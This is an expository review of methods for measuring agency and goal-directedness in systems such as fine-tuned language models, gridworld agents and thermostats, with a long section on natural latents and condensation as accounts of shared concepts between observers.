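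Xu and Rivera also fine-tuned copies of Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta, on maths problems. The training signal came from every token of a text (a token is a word or part of a word), or from only one or ten random tokens. They treated the sparser signal as analogous to a goal that few situations reward. They then applied a classifier to the models' activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes a text. On models fine-tuned with a different set of maths problems, the classifier ranked one-token training as sparsest, then ten-token training, then training on every token. They report an accuracy of over 70%.

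This is a positive control for detecting a training method. It does not show whether sparser training produces more goal-directed models. Xu and Rivera warn against assuming that policies trained in a certain way are goal-directed, because that is the hypothesis they want to test. They also note that the classifier may have picked up side effects of fine-tuning.

Rajcic and Søgaard challenge this approach with a positive control. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two artificial classification tasks, then used linear and non-linear classifiers to try to identify a network's task from its raw weights. Both kinds of classifier performed at chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks don't encode goals directly, since many different sets of weights can serve the same goal, though they acknowledge that their classifiers may have been unsuitable.

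A network's weights determine everything it does, so they must contain the missing information unless one solution happens to fit both tasks. An analyst could run the networks on test inputs and compare their answers, but a classifier can miss the information. For example, if a network multiplies its input by a and then by b, only the product ab matters. The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) give the same behaviour, while (1, −1) and (−1, 1) give the opposite. Both pairs average zero, and no straight line separates them. A non-linear classifier can learn the distinction, but it may need far more examples for larger networks, which have many more equivalent sets of weights.

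The experiment is therefore a reason for caution about reading goals from raw weights, but only weak evidence against Xu and Rivera's method. Their classifier used activations, and all their models started from the same copy of Llama, so a given position in the network probably had a similar role in each. Their classifier also had to detect a type of training signal, whereas Rajcic and Søgaard's had to identify a task.

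Xu and Rivera's own negative control is more damaging. They trained policies for a simulated taxi that picks up and delivers a passenger, then randomly changed 70 to 80 of each policy's actions so that the taxi got stuck in loops. Their classifiers gave the damaged policies about the same ratings as the originals. They then swapped every action for another, but made sure that policies which stayed in place still did. The ratings again didn't change. They concluded that the classifiers had probably learned to measure how often a policy stays in place. They also doubted whether the test's definition of incoherence was suitable, but a rating that stays the same after every action has changed can hardly be measuring the pursuit of a particular goal.

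### Untrained networks as a baseline

Researchers who look for concepts inside networks have had the same problem. They often use sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activations as a sum of a few features from a long list, in the hope that each feature corresponds to a concept. To check the features, they have a language model write an explanation of each one, then measure how well the explanation predicts where the feature is active.

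Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this procedure to language models with random weights. For the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, explanations of the random version scored about as well as explanations of the trained version. For the smallest models, the trained versions had a clearer advantage.

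In a second control, Heap and colleagues kept the trained weights but replaced the input for each token with fresh random noise, and this time the explanations scored close to chance. Noise removes the structure of the text as well as any trace of learning, while random weights remove only the learning. The structure matters because a feature that responds to a single word is easy to explain even in a network that has learned nothing. An analyst who ran only the noise control would have missed this and concluded that the procedure was sound. For an agency measure, the equivalent of random weights is an untrained copy of the same program in the same environment.

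Heap and colleagues found that another measurement, how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens, did separate trained from randomised networks. In trained networks the spread increased in later layers, which suggests more abstract features, while in randomised networks the features stayed tied to one or a few tokens.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead of the network. They kept some of its components at or near random values and trained the rest. These partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. In a test of whether editing features changes a model's output as intended, the partly random autoencoders scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72.

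They also built a positive control from artificial data with 3,200 known features, about 20 of which were active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, all four autoencoder designs reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data. Yet three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, largely the most common ones, and the best recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, the best design recovered 99.9%, while one of the others found only 3 of the 3,200 features and still reproduced about two-thirds of the variation.

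## Thermostats, stones and simple machines as test cases

Devices that behave predictably are harder negative controls than random behaviour. No goal predicts a coin-tossing mouse well, but an analyst can nearly always find a goal that predicts a device that always does the same thing. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* gives the example of a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°. An observer could say that its goal is to set the room to 20°, or that a rock's goal is to convince everyone that it is a rock. MEG has the same problem when the target is the device's own action.

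### Running in circles and following walls

Orseau and colleagues tested their measure on two orderly runs. In one, a triangle circled for 25 steps. The device mixture scored 18.01 and the agent mixture scored 37.48, which gives odds of about 290 million to 1 for "device". In the other run, the triangle turned whenever it faced a wall. The scores were 20.09 and 45.55, or odds of about 110 billion to 1 for "device".

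If the triangle circles on empty floor, it meets only four situations, one for each direction of travel, and always responds to each in the same way. Learning each response over six or seven visits adds about 4.5 nats to the tally rule's score, for a total of about 18. Uniform guessing would score 25 × ln 4 = 34.66 nats, so the agent mixture did worse than guessing, because none of the four balloons explains a loop.

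But the list of goals did not include "keep running round this loop". Suppose the analyst adds 1,000 such goals, one for each of 1,000 possible loops, and gives them equal weight. Under one of them, every move is the single best move, so the agent score is about ln 26 + ln 1,000 = 10.2 nats. The odds are now about 2,500 to 1 for "agent". If the analyst also adds 1,000 simple device rules, and one of them (such as "turn right after every move") fits the run perfectly, the odds are about even. The original verdict was sensible, but it depended on a short list of goals.

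Orseau and colleagues remark that the wall-following run seems more agent-like than circling or moving at random, and that an observer might be tempted to say the triangle "wants to avoid walls". They did not include that goal either, but it would hardly have improved the predictions. Away from the walls, all four moves serve the goal equally well, so it predicts no better than guessing. Beside a single wall, it still leaves three good moves, for a loss of ln 3, or 1.10 nats, per step, whereas the rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right" predicts the exact move. Vague goals are therefore less likely to cause false positives than goals made to fit the record.

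### Stones and lecterns

A thrown stone follows a parabola. Orseau and colleagues point out that saying the stone "wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain this shape, since a zigzag would also end at the ground. Newton's laws predict every point on the path from the stone's initial position and velocity, so the physical description is better.

Even this case depends on which goals the analyst permits. Physicists can derive the parabola from the principle of least action, by which the stone takes the path that minimises (strictly, makes stationary) a quantity called the action. An analyst who allowed "minimise the action" as a goal would predict the path exactly. Few people would conclude that stones are agents, so the stone is still a good control. But it tests the list of goals as well as the formula.

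*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) discusses an even simpler object, a lectern. If the lectern believes that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, we would correctly predict that it will stay put. Dennett rejects this attribution because it adds no predictive power. We already knew that the lectern would do nothing, and we chose its beliefs and desires to match.

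An agency measure needs some equivalent of the prior knowledge that furniture stays where it is. If a lectern could stay put or move in any of four directions, and the target is its position, MEG gives it a score of ln 5, or 1.61 nats, for every moment it stays put, because the baseline treats all five options as equally likely. A baseline in which furniture stays put would reduce the score to zero.

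Kenton and colleagues object that a measure based only on what a system actually does may count a rock that happens to block a pipe as an agent. They add that where only a few behaviours are possible, a goal can't shorten a description that is already very short. Both objections apply if the analyst treats the rock's size as a choice between "fits" and "too small" and lists one goal, stopping the water. After T observations of a rock that fits, the device and agent mixtures both have a likelihood of 1/(T + 1). The odds between them therefore stay even however long the analyst watches, while MEG gives the rock the full score of 0.69.

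### One thermostat, two descriptions

Orseau and colleagues place the thermostat on a "knife edge" between device and agent because it can be described about equally simply as a reactive rule ("if the temperature is below the setting, start heating") or as a goal ("keep the temperature close to the setting"). They consider a go-playing program much easier to describe by its goal of winning than by its long list of numerical weights, even if it only reacts to the board without searching ahead.

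What counts as "equally simple" depends heavily on the language of description. Suppose, for example, that a thermostat reads whole degrees from 10 to 26. Each minute the room warms by one degree if the heater is on and cools by one degree if it is off. The thermostat turns the heater on at 19° or below and off at 20° or above.

The goal version is "end the next minute as close as possible to 19.5°". At 19°, heating leads to 20°, half a degree from the target, while not heating leads to 18°, one and a half degrees away. At every other reading too, the goal gives the same behaviour as the rule. There are 16 possible targets, from 10.5° to 25.5°, so naming one takes 4 bits.

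The reactive version can be written in at least two ways. A threshold language also has 16 possible rules, so naming the right one takes 4 bits. A lookup table lists "on" or "off" for each of the 17 readings, which takes 17 bits. But a record of behaviour covers only the entries that the thermostat has used. If nobody disturbs the room, the temperature alternates between 19° and 20°, and two bits are enough to describe everything that happens. An experimenter can test the other entries by opening windows or bringing in a stove.

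The table gives the resulting odds, starting from even prior odds. In the last row, a goal must also specify which of eight quantities it concerns, such as temperature or humidity, and only temperature fits the record.

| Language for rules | Language for goals | Odds if the room is left alone | Odds after all 17 readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | Target temperature | 4 to 1 for "device" | 8,192 to 1 for "agent" |
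| Threshold | Target temperature | Even | Even |
| Threshold | Quantity and target | 8 to 1 for "device" | 8 to 1 for "device" |

In the first row, extra evidence reverses the verdict, but it shows only that the thermostat has a threshold. A lookup table cannot express this regularity, so the evidence counts in favor of the goal hypothesis. If the device hypothesis can also use a threshold rule, both hypotheses make the same predictions at every temperature. Further observation then cannot change the odds, which depend only on how many bits each language uses to state its hypothesis.

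To tell whether a thermostat follows a fixed rule or pursues a goal, an experimenter has to change what the heater does. Kenton and colleagues consider replacing the heater with a cooler. The existing thermostat would still turn the unit on when the room is cold, making the room colder, so they don't count the thermostat as an agent. Designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent.

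### Where other accounts put the thermostat

Computer scientists have often described thermostats in terms of beliefs or agency. McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, argued that even machines this simple "can be said to have beliefs". He distinguished whether such a description is legitimate from whether it is useful, and held that it is most straightforward for machines whose structure we know, such as thermostats, but most useful for systems whose structure we hardly know. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) looks for a theory of the sense in which even a thermostat behaves like an agent. It treats a system as if it were trying to maximise the probability of some goal event.

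Stricter accounts of agency require more than regulation. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) notes that some approaches in AI extend agency to thermostats, but reserves the term for systems that deliberate using a model of the world. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, requires five elements: perception, intent, a capacity to weigh what matters in the situation, constraint and feedback. An ordinary thermostat is not an agent by this definition because it cannot weigh what matters.

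Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, try to settle such cases by looking at how a system processes information. They define three classes:

- **Class I** systems react without memory. The output is the input multiplied by some factor, plus noise, so an observer who knows the system can recover the input from the output.
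- **Class II** systems apply a fixed transformation that can lose information, for example by filtering the input or comparing it with a threshold. They can have an internal state that stores traces of past inputs.
- **Class III** systems also change the transformation itself in response to their own past outputs.

Kagan and colleagues treat Class III as necessary but not sufficient for agency. They put "classical on/off thermostats" in Class I and "Bang Bang thermostats" in Class II, so neither type qualifies as an agent.

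This division is unstable because the same appliance appears in both classes. Engineers call control that switches abruptly between two states "bang-bang", and most household thermostats work this way. By the definitions, they seem to belong in Class II. An observer who sees that the heater is on can tell that the room is below the setting, but not what the temperature is, and Kagan and colleagues include comparison with a threshold among the Class II operations. Many thermostats also have a simple memory. One that turns on below 19° and off above 21° may be on or off at 20°, depending on whether the room has been warming or cooling.

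The simulation that illustrates Class I doesn't settle the matter, because its "thermostat" doesn't respond to temperature. An external clock switches it between two levels of amplification, whatever the input. Kagan and colleagues compare this circuit with a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on past voltage, and with a memristor that adjusts its own sensitivity. When they plot output against input, the clocked circuit produces no loop, the ordinary memristor retraces a fixed loop, and the adaptive one traces a loop that drifts over time. Their tests distinguish these three circuits, but none is a working thermostat.

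The line between Classes II and III also depends on how the system is described. The adaptive memristor counts as Class III because its gain and bias change with its activity, but fixed equations govern those changes. If an analyst treats gain and bias as additional internal states, the whole device follows a fixed rule and moves to Class II. Kagan and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the ordinary memristor, whose changing resistance they count as a state. This dependence on description is a serious problem for them because they want agency to be a feature of the system, not of an observer's perspective.

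Class III is also easy to reach. If a thermostat lowers its threshold by a hundredth of a degree each time it switches on, its transformation depends on its past outputs. Kagan and colleagues could accept this, since Class III is only a necessary condition, but it means their test would not exclude every simple machine.

### A zero that cannot fail

Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence*, proposes a scale on which passive matter scores exactly zero. It measures intelligence and not agency, but it illustrates a problem that any measure with a passive baseline can have. The analyst chooses a set V of outcomes that are valid but unlikely without the system, and calculates

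score = (P(V) − P₀(V)) / P₀(V)

Here P₀ gives the probabilities under passive conditions and P gives them with the system operating. If an unheated room has a 1% chance of staying near 20° all night and a thermostat raises this to 90%, the thermostat scores 89.

Passive matter scores zero because it is the baseline, which makes P and P₀ the same. Chattopadhyay acknowledges that this result is true "by construction". A control is informative only if a bad measure could fail it, and here anything would score zero if the analyst made it the baseline. The thermostat would score zero too if the heated room were the baseline. Chattopadhyay gets the range of 1 to 99 for simple feedback controllers by assuming, not measuring, that they make the chosen outcomes between 2 and 100 times as likely.

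The rock in the pipe would be a better test. Suppose a cellar has a 1% chance of staying dry when the pipe is clear and a 100% chance when the rock is in it. With the clear pipe as the baseline, the rock scores 99, as high as the best simple controllers. Including the rock in the baseline reduces its score to zero, but the analyst would need a reason to include the rock and leave out the thermostat. Chattopadhyay warns that poor baselines can inflate or suppress the score, and regards the choice of baseline as one of the conditions for a meaningful measurement.

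The same paper proposes a control that the measure could fail. Raising a language model's "temperature" makes its choice of words more random. This produces rarer text, but beyond some point the text stops making sense. Chattopadhyay predicts that the score will peak at an intermediate temperature. If the score kept rising as the text became incoherent, the measure would be giving higher scores to randomness.

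### The circularity objection

Nobody has an independent test of whether a thermostat is an agent, whereas a laboratory can confirm that an antibiotic prevents biofilm before using it as a control. An analyst who believes that a thermostat isn't an agent will choose a measure that gives it a low score, and may then present this score as a successful control. Kagan and colleagues come close to doing this. They reject definitions based only on behaviour, partly because most people would not want to call a thermostat a true agent, and then propose a hierarchy that puts thermostats near the bottom.

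The gridworld runs have a milder version of the same problem. Orseau and colleagues call circling a "prototypical example" of device-like behaviour, but that is their own judgement, and they suggest comparing their results with other people's. How the runs were produced doesn't settle which ones show device-like behaviour, because the experimenter could dictate the triangle's moves in all of them.

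One way to avoid the circularity is to test measures only on undisputed cases. Almost everyone agrees that a lectern has no goals, so a measure that assigns it one is wrong. But these cases are so far from the boundary between agents and non-agents that many poor measures would also pass. For example, a rule that counted everything with a battery as an agent would correctly exclude stones and lecterns.

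Analysts can also test whether a measure ranks systems correctly, instead of whether it classifies each one correctly as an agent or not. Dennett starts with a basic thermostat, which could just as well regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. He then imagines giving it an eye to recognise shivering occupants, an ear to hear how cold people say they are, some knowledge of geography, and the ability to choose its fuel, buy it from the cheapest reliable dealer and check the weather stripping. Each addition makes it less suitable for any job other than heating rooms. People who disagree about where agency begins may still agree that each version is more of an agent than the last, and a sound measure should rank them in that order.

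The ranking test also has weaknesses. Someone who thinks that only self-modification matters would not rank a thermostat higher for having more sensors if its program stayed fixed. The additions also increase the number of available actions, which raises the maximum MEG. The analyst should therefore hold the number of actions constant, or at least report each score as a share of its maximum.

I find the third reply the most convincing, which is to match a device and a goal-seeker on their outward behaviour. For example, a programmer writes a planner that finds the shortest route to a magenta balloon, records its moves, and builds a second program that replays them. In the original layout both programs make the same moves, so any measure based on behaviour must give them the same score. The experimenter then moves the balloon. The planner takes a new route while the replay repeats the old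 one, so their scores should now differ. No one has to decide whether the planner is "really" an agent, because the programmer built the difference between the two programs.

A replay is a better control than a complete table of the planner's responses to every possible layout. The table would behave like the planner in every layout, so no behavioural measure could tell them apart. The table also can't serve as a control because, as with the reactive go program, it is disputed whether it should count as an agent.

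### A control set

The set below combines these replies, and an analyst would run it alongside the random policies. The analyst should fix the goals, rules and weights before scoring anything, as in a preregistered multiverse analysis.

| Control | Expected result | What a failure would indicate |
|---|---|---|
| A lectern that stays put | No agency | The measure rewards predictability, or its baseline assumes that furniture moves at random. |
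| A triangle running in circles, with loops on the list of goals | No agency | Goals made to fit the record cost too little compared with device rules. |
| A wall-following triangle, with "avoid walls" on the list | No agency | The devices lack the inputs or rules they need, or the measure gives vague goals too much credit. |
| A rock that blocks a pipe, before and after the pipe widens | No agency in either case | The measure counts accidental success as pursuit of a goal. |
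| A thermostat, scored in several description languages | Similar odds in each | The verdict depends on the coding, so the analyst should report a range. |
| Dennett's series of richer thermostats | Rising scores | The measure responds to something other than the added abilities, or the analyst disputes the order. |
| A planner and its replay, in the original layout | Equal scores | The calculation contains an error, or uses information other than behaviour. |
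| The same pair after the balloon moves | A higher score for the planner | The measure cannot detect adaptation, or the new layout still suits the old route. |

MEG fails the first control if the analyst uses the lectern's position as the target and a uniform baseline, and it fails the fourth while the rock still fits the pipe. The agent-or-device probability fails the second with the enlarged list of goals, and gives only even odds on the fourth. The thermostat is the only item with no required verdict. An analyst can check whether its result is stable without first deciding whether thermostats are agents.

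## When two observers must share a concept: natural latents

Comparing observers is one way to find out whether a concept comes from the data or from an observer's model. Suppose two weather stations in the same town each record whether it is cloudy and whether it is raining. Alice and Bob study these records and make exactly the same predictions about them, but explain them with different latent variables. Their identical predictions don't guarantee that anyone could work out Alice's concept from Bob's.

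Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be certain that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses. If it is, anyone who knows Bob's variable can in principle calculate hers. The answer depends on two conditions, mediation and redundancy. A latent variable that meets both is a natural latent.

### Mediation and redundancy

Both conditions require a division of the data into parts, X1 and X2, such as the records of the two stations. A latent variable Λ mediates between the parts if

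P(X1, X2 | Λ) = P(X1 | Λ) × P(X2 | Λ)

This means once an observer knows Λ, neither part gives any further information about the other. The mediation error, I(X1; X2 | Λ), is any information they still give about each other. In the literature on natural latents, it is usually measured in bits, and one bit is about 0.69 nats.

Λ is redundant if each part determines its value without the other:

Λ = f1(X1) = f2(X2) for some functions f1 and f2

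The redundancy errors are H(Λ | X1) and H(Λ | X2), the entropy that remains in Λ when an observer has seen only X1 or only X2.

The temperature of a gas in equilibrium approximately meets both conditions. Any region with enough molecules gives a precise estimate of the temperature, so the temperature is redundant. Because the molecules move chaotically, two well-separated regions have almost nothing in common besides the temperature, so it also mediates between them. A die's bias also mediates between two batches of rolls, and it is nearly redundant if both batches are long, because they then give almost the same estimate of the bias.

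A variable can meet one condition without the other. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, an observer can read a bicycle's colour from any small patch of a photograph of it. The colour is therefore redundant, but it doesn't mediate between the patches if they also share lighting.

### Any mediator determines any redundant variable

Let Λ be any mediator and R any redundant variable. Suppose that someone who knows Λ is still unsure about R. They could then learn R by looking at X1, and this would give them new information about X2, because X2 also determines R. But once Λ is known, X1 gives no further information about X2. So Λ must determine R.

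The errors add when the conditions hold only approximately:

H(R | Λ) ≤ I(X1; X2 | Λ) + H(R | X1) + H(R | X2)

*Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* derives this kind of bound in a few lines of algebra. Given Λ, seeing X1 would remove some of the uncertainty about R and leave the rest. The uncertainty left is at most H(R | X1). The uncertainty removed is at most the information that X1 gives about X2 once Λ is known, plus H(R | X2).

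A natural latent is both a mediator and a redundant variable. If Alice and Bob each have one, each determines the other, so the two carry the same information. A natural latent is also the smallest mediator, since every other mediator contains its information, and the largest redundant variable, since it contains the information in all the others. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that this could lead different minds to the same concepts. A system that can pass on only a little information would tend to keep the smallest mediator, and one that must cope with missing inputs would tend to track redundant information. Whether trained neural networks do this is an empirical question.

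### Two batches of coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell work through an example with a coin whose probability of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone flips it in two batches of 1,000. The coin's bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The redundant variable is the median of the first batch, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often.

The first batch determines its own median exactly, and the second batch nearly determines that median, with an error of 0.058 bits. Almost all of this error comes from coins that are close to fair. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03 either way, so the majority is uncertain for about 6% of possible biases, and the uncertainty there is roughly one bit.

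If both redundancy errors are taken to be 0.058, then by the theorem the bias determines the median to within 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. One of the two errors is actually zero, so the bound tightens to 0.058 bits. A direct calculation gives about 0.041 bits, not far below that bound.

The median is a poor natural latent, however, because it explains little of what the batches share. They share about 3.9 bits of information, and knowing which side was in the majority accounts for less than one bit. An analyst could keep more detail by sorting the proportion of heads in the first batch into narrower bands. The approximate errors are as follows.

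| Equal bands for the proportion of heads | Redundancy error (bits) | Mediation error (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (the median) | 0.06 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 1.0 |

Narrower bands explain more, but the second batch is then more likely to fall in a different band from the first.

Larger batches reduce the redundancy error. For the median, the error is about 0.18 bits with batches of 100 flips and 0.018 bits with batches of 10,000. If each part is a single flip, the error is 0.92 bits, so one flip gives very little information about the other. Wentworth and Lorell's general error bound also gets worse as the number of parts grows. They therefore recommend treating 1,000 rolls of a die as two parts of 500 instead of 1,000 parts of one.

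### The translatability theorem

Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X1 and X2, and each uses a latent variable that mediates between X1 and X2. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice's variable is a function of every variable Bob could use if and only if hers is a natural latent.

The "if" half follows from the result about mediators, because Alice's variable is redundant and Bob's is a mediator. For the "only if" half, Bob could use X1 as his latent variable. X1 is a mediator, since someone who already knows X1 can't learn more about it from X2. Alice's variable must therefore be a function of X1. Bob could equally use X2, so her variable must also be a function of X2, and being a function of both is the redundancy condition.

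The theorem also assumes that Alice's variable mediates. Otherwise she could use a constant, which is a function of any variable Bob might choose but gives her no information.

The "only if" half depends on allowing Bob any mediator, however strange. A real observer is very unlikely to use the full record of one weather station as a concept. If all realistic observers avoid such mediators, they might share concepts that are not redundant, and the theorem doesn't rule this out.

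The guarantee is also only that a function exists. If Bob's latent variable were an encrypted copy of X1, it would determine Alice's concept, but in practice nobody could compute her concept from it without the key. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that two agents who want to communicate still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents.

### When predictions are only nearly the same

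The theorem tolerates small errors in mediation and redundancy, but it may fail when Alice's and Bob's predictions differ slightly. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) describes a channel that takes in a million random bits (X1) and outputs a million bits (X2). Alice is almost certain that the channel copies its input, while Bob is almost certain that it produces unrelated noise. Each assigns the other's view a probability of 2^−50, or about one in a quadrillion.

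For Alice, the whole message is a natural latent, with an error of about a billionth of a bit. For Bob, a constant is a natural latent with an equally small error, because he sees almost nothing to explain. Their concepts differ by a million bits, but the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, is only about 50 bits. A divergence that is small relative to the size of the system therefore doesn't guarantee similar latents.

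In this example, though, 50 bits is a large disagreement. After Alice and Bob watched a single transmission, the odds would be about 2^50 to 1 against whichever of them was wrong, so they could not both keep their views. The counterexample rules out a general theorem based on this divergence, but it doesn't show that observers who have learned from similar data will end up with very different concepts.

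In a discussion of their 2025 paper, Wentworth and Lorell accept that the theorem isn't always robust to approximate agreement, but say that a version based on Solomonoff's prior is. Robustness matters for one of the uses they hope for, which is letting scientists choose concepts that are certain to carry over into later theories, as Newtonian gravity carries over into general relativity. Those two theories make slightly different predictions, so the exact theorem doesn't apply to them.

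### When Bob's concept explains too little

To see what happens if Bob's latent variable doesn't fully mediate, suppose the town's weather is equally likely to be clear, cloudy but dry, or rainy, and the two stations always agree. Let X1 be one station's records and X2 the other's. Alice's variable, which distinguishes all three kinds of weather, is then an exact natural latent.

Bob's variable is "cloudy or not", and his model predicts the stations' agreement about rain through a direct link between them. On cloudy days, which are two-thirds of all days, one station's rain record still gives him one bit of information about the other's. His mediation error is therefore 0.67 bits. Knowing only Bob's variable also leaves 0.67 bits of uncertainty about Alice's, the maximum the error bound allows.

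Bob might instead spread his explanation over several interacting concepts. The theorem then applies to all of them together and doesn't determine which of them contains Alice's concept.

### Noise and the existence of natural latents

Two parts have an exact natural latent only if some quantity can be determined with certainty from either part alone, and the parts are independent given that quantity. A little noise is enough to prevent this. In an example from *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026), X1 is a fair coin toss and X2 is a copy of it, except that 1% of the time a fresh toss replaces the copy. The two variables still share 0.955 bits of information, compared with 1 bit without noise. But every value of X1 can now occur with every value of X2, so only a constant can be determined with certainty from either variable alone.

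The same article connects natural latents to two older quantities in information theory. Gács and Körner's common information (1973) is the entropy of the largest exactly redundant variable, and Wyner's (1975) is the least information that an exact mediator must carry about the data. The mutual information, which measures how much knowing X1 reduces uncertainty about X2, lies between them, and an exact natural latent exists only when all three are equal. If X2 differs from X1 in 10% of cases, Gács and Körner's common information is 0 bits, the mutual information is 0.53 bits, and Wyner's common information is 0.87 bits.

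*Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) calculates how small the errors can be for two measurements that follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. It uses a weaker redundancy error, which is the information that X2 adds about the latent variable once an observer has seen X1. If the measurements still have a correlation of r after the observer learns the latent variable, the smallest possible redundancy error for each part is

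½ log₂ [(1 + ρ) / (1 + r)]

When ρ = 0.8, the measurements share 0.74 bits. A latent variable that explains all of this has r = 0 and a redundancy error of 0.42 bits per part. Leaving 0.05 bits unexplained lowers the redundancy error to 0.26 bits. As ρ approaches 1, the redundancy error of a full mediator rises towards half a bit, but it drops to zero when the measurements are identical.

The coin's exact bias also has a redundancy error of about half a bit in this weaker sense, however long the batches are. A second batch doubles the sample, which halves the variance of the estimate and so adds half a bit of information about the bias. Half a bit out of 3.9 is a modest error, and the proportion shrinks as the batches get longer, because the information they share keeps growing.

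The size of the error has to be judged relative to the concept. *Alfred Harwood's Shortform* points out that two trivial latent variables are always available. The first copies one of the parts, and its only error is the entropy of that part given the other. The second is a constant, and its only error is the mutual information between the parts. For the coin toss with a copy that is wrong 10% of the time, the error is 0.47 bits for copying and 0.53 bits for the constant.

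Alice could therefore use the coin toss as her concept while Bob had no concept, and both would have natural latents to within about half a bit. The theorem's bound on the difference is 0.47 + 0.53 = 1 bit, which is all the information in Alice's concept. So when each error is about half the information in the concept, the theorem may guarantee nothing. In a computer search over a family of small distributions, Harwood and Jeremy Gillen found that the best latent variable with a definite value for each observation was usually one of these two trivial ones.

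### Stochastic and deterministic natural latents

An older definition uses the weaker redundancy error. Wentworth and Lorell call the latents that satisfy it stochastic natural latents, and these can contain details that neither part of the data reveals. In an example from a reader's comment on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025), the temperature of a bathroom affects both whether the mirror is foggy and whether you have goose pimples. Suppose the mirror fogs at exactly the temperatures that don't give you goose pimples. Once you have seen the mirror, you learn nothing more about the temperature from your skin, and vice versa. The temperature is therefore a stochastic natural latent, even though you can't work out the exact temperature from either observation.

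The deterministic natural latent is the coarser variable "warm enough for fog or not", which you can read from either the mirror or your skin. The translatability theorem is about deterministic natural latents, but stochastic ones are easier to find in data, because an analyst can look for three variables each of which mediates between the other two. It would therefore be useful to know that whenever a good stochastic natural latent exists, a comparably good deterministic one does too.

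Wentworth and Lorell published a proof of this in August 2025, but one step was invalid. In January 2026, *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* reported a numerical search in which the total error of the best deterministic variable was never more than about 1.82 times that of the best stochastic one.

*Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic* gave a new proof in August 2026, and a computer has checked it in the proof language Lean. The proof settles the question for two parts, and its method is specific to that case. Its constants, 698 or 1,771 depending on how the result is stated, are far larger than the search suggests. With a factor of 698, even a stochastic error of 0.002 bits guarantees only that the deterministic error is at most about 1.4 bits. The proof therefore gives little information about concepts with ordinary amounts of noise,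 such as the coin's bias.

### The choice of parts

Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob can agree on some way of dividing the data. They usually picture the parts as separated in space or time, but the mathematics doesn't require this. Much depends on the division in the weather station example, where four readings, two of rain and two of cloud, can be divided into two parts in seven ways.

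| Division | Number of ways | Exact natural latent |
|---|---|---|
| One rain reading; the other three readings | 2 | Rain or no rain |
| One cloud reading; the other three readings | 2 | Cloudy or clear |
| One rain and one cloud reading in each part | 2 | Clear, dry cloud or rain |
| Both rain readings; both cloud readings | 1 | None |

In the last row, "no rain" can occur with either "clear" or "cloudy", so a redundant variable must have the same value for all three. "Rain" occurs with "cloudy", so it must have that value too. The only redundant variable is therefore a constant, which leaves 0.25 bits of dependence between rain and cloud unexplained. The weather, the records and everyone's predictions are the same in all seven cases, but Alice's concept of the weather is an exact natural latent in only two of them.

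The theorem therefore leaves the modeler almost no freedom to choose the concept once they have chosen how to divide the world into parts, since any two exact natural latents for the same division carry the same information. But it doesn't determine which division to use. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that agents who want to communicate should look for parts of the world that have natural latents. An analyst who does this can still pick the division that produces a favoured concept, so they should report the other reasonable divisions too.

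Temperature holds up well in such a check because it is a natural latent for almost any two large, well-separated regions of a gas. But it too depends on dividing the gas by region. If one part contains the positions of all the molecules and the other their velocities, the temperature is no longer redundant, because in an ideal gas at equilibrium in a fixed container, the positions give no information about how fast the molecules are moving.

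## Agreement on whole sets of concepts: condensation

A natural latent is a single variable, but most descriptions of the world use many concepts, some about a few observations and some about all of them. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem doesn't show which of Bob's several concepts matches Alice's. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) covers this case by specifying which observations each latent variable helps to explain.

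### Filing latents under observations

*Elementary Condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives a small example. A fair coin picks the topic "animals" or "tools". For each of three positions, another toss picks one of two words on that topic (cat or dog, hammer or saw). The topic and each choice of word contribute one bit of information. Any word reveals the topic, so one word carries two bits, two words carry three and all three carry four.

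In Eisenstat's theory, a latent variable model has one latent variable Y_A for each non-empty set A of observations, and Y_A contributes only to the observations in A. Most of these latents are usually constant, so an analyst can ignore them. The only requirement is that the latents contributing to an observation together determine it. For the three words, Alice could assign the topic to the latent for {1, 2, 3} and each choice of word to the latent for that word's position alone.

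Demski's *Condensation* (2025), a review of the theory, compares this to an information desk with a shelf of notebooks, each tagged with one or more questions. A visitor asks several questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The cost is the total amount of text fetched. For a set B of observations, the conditioned score measures this cost in bits:

χ(B) = Σ H(Y_A | all latents filed under larger sets that contain A)

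The sum runs over every A that overlaps B. The entropies are conditional because a clerk who fetches Y_A also fetches everything filed above it, so Y_A adds only the information that isn't already filed above. If Alice files the whole first word under {1} instead of just the choice of word, the entry still adds only 1 bit, because she already has the topic.

The score can never be lower than the joint entropy of the observations asked about:

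χ(B) ≥ H(X_B)

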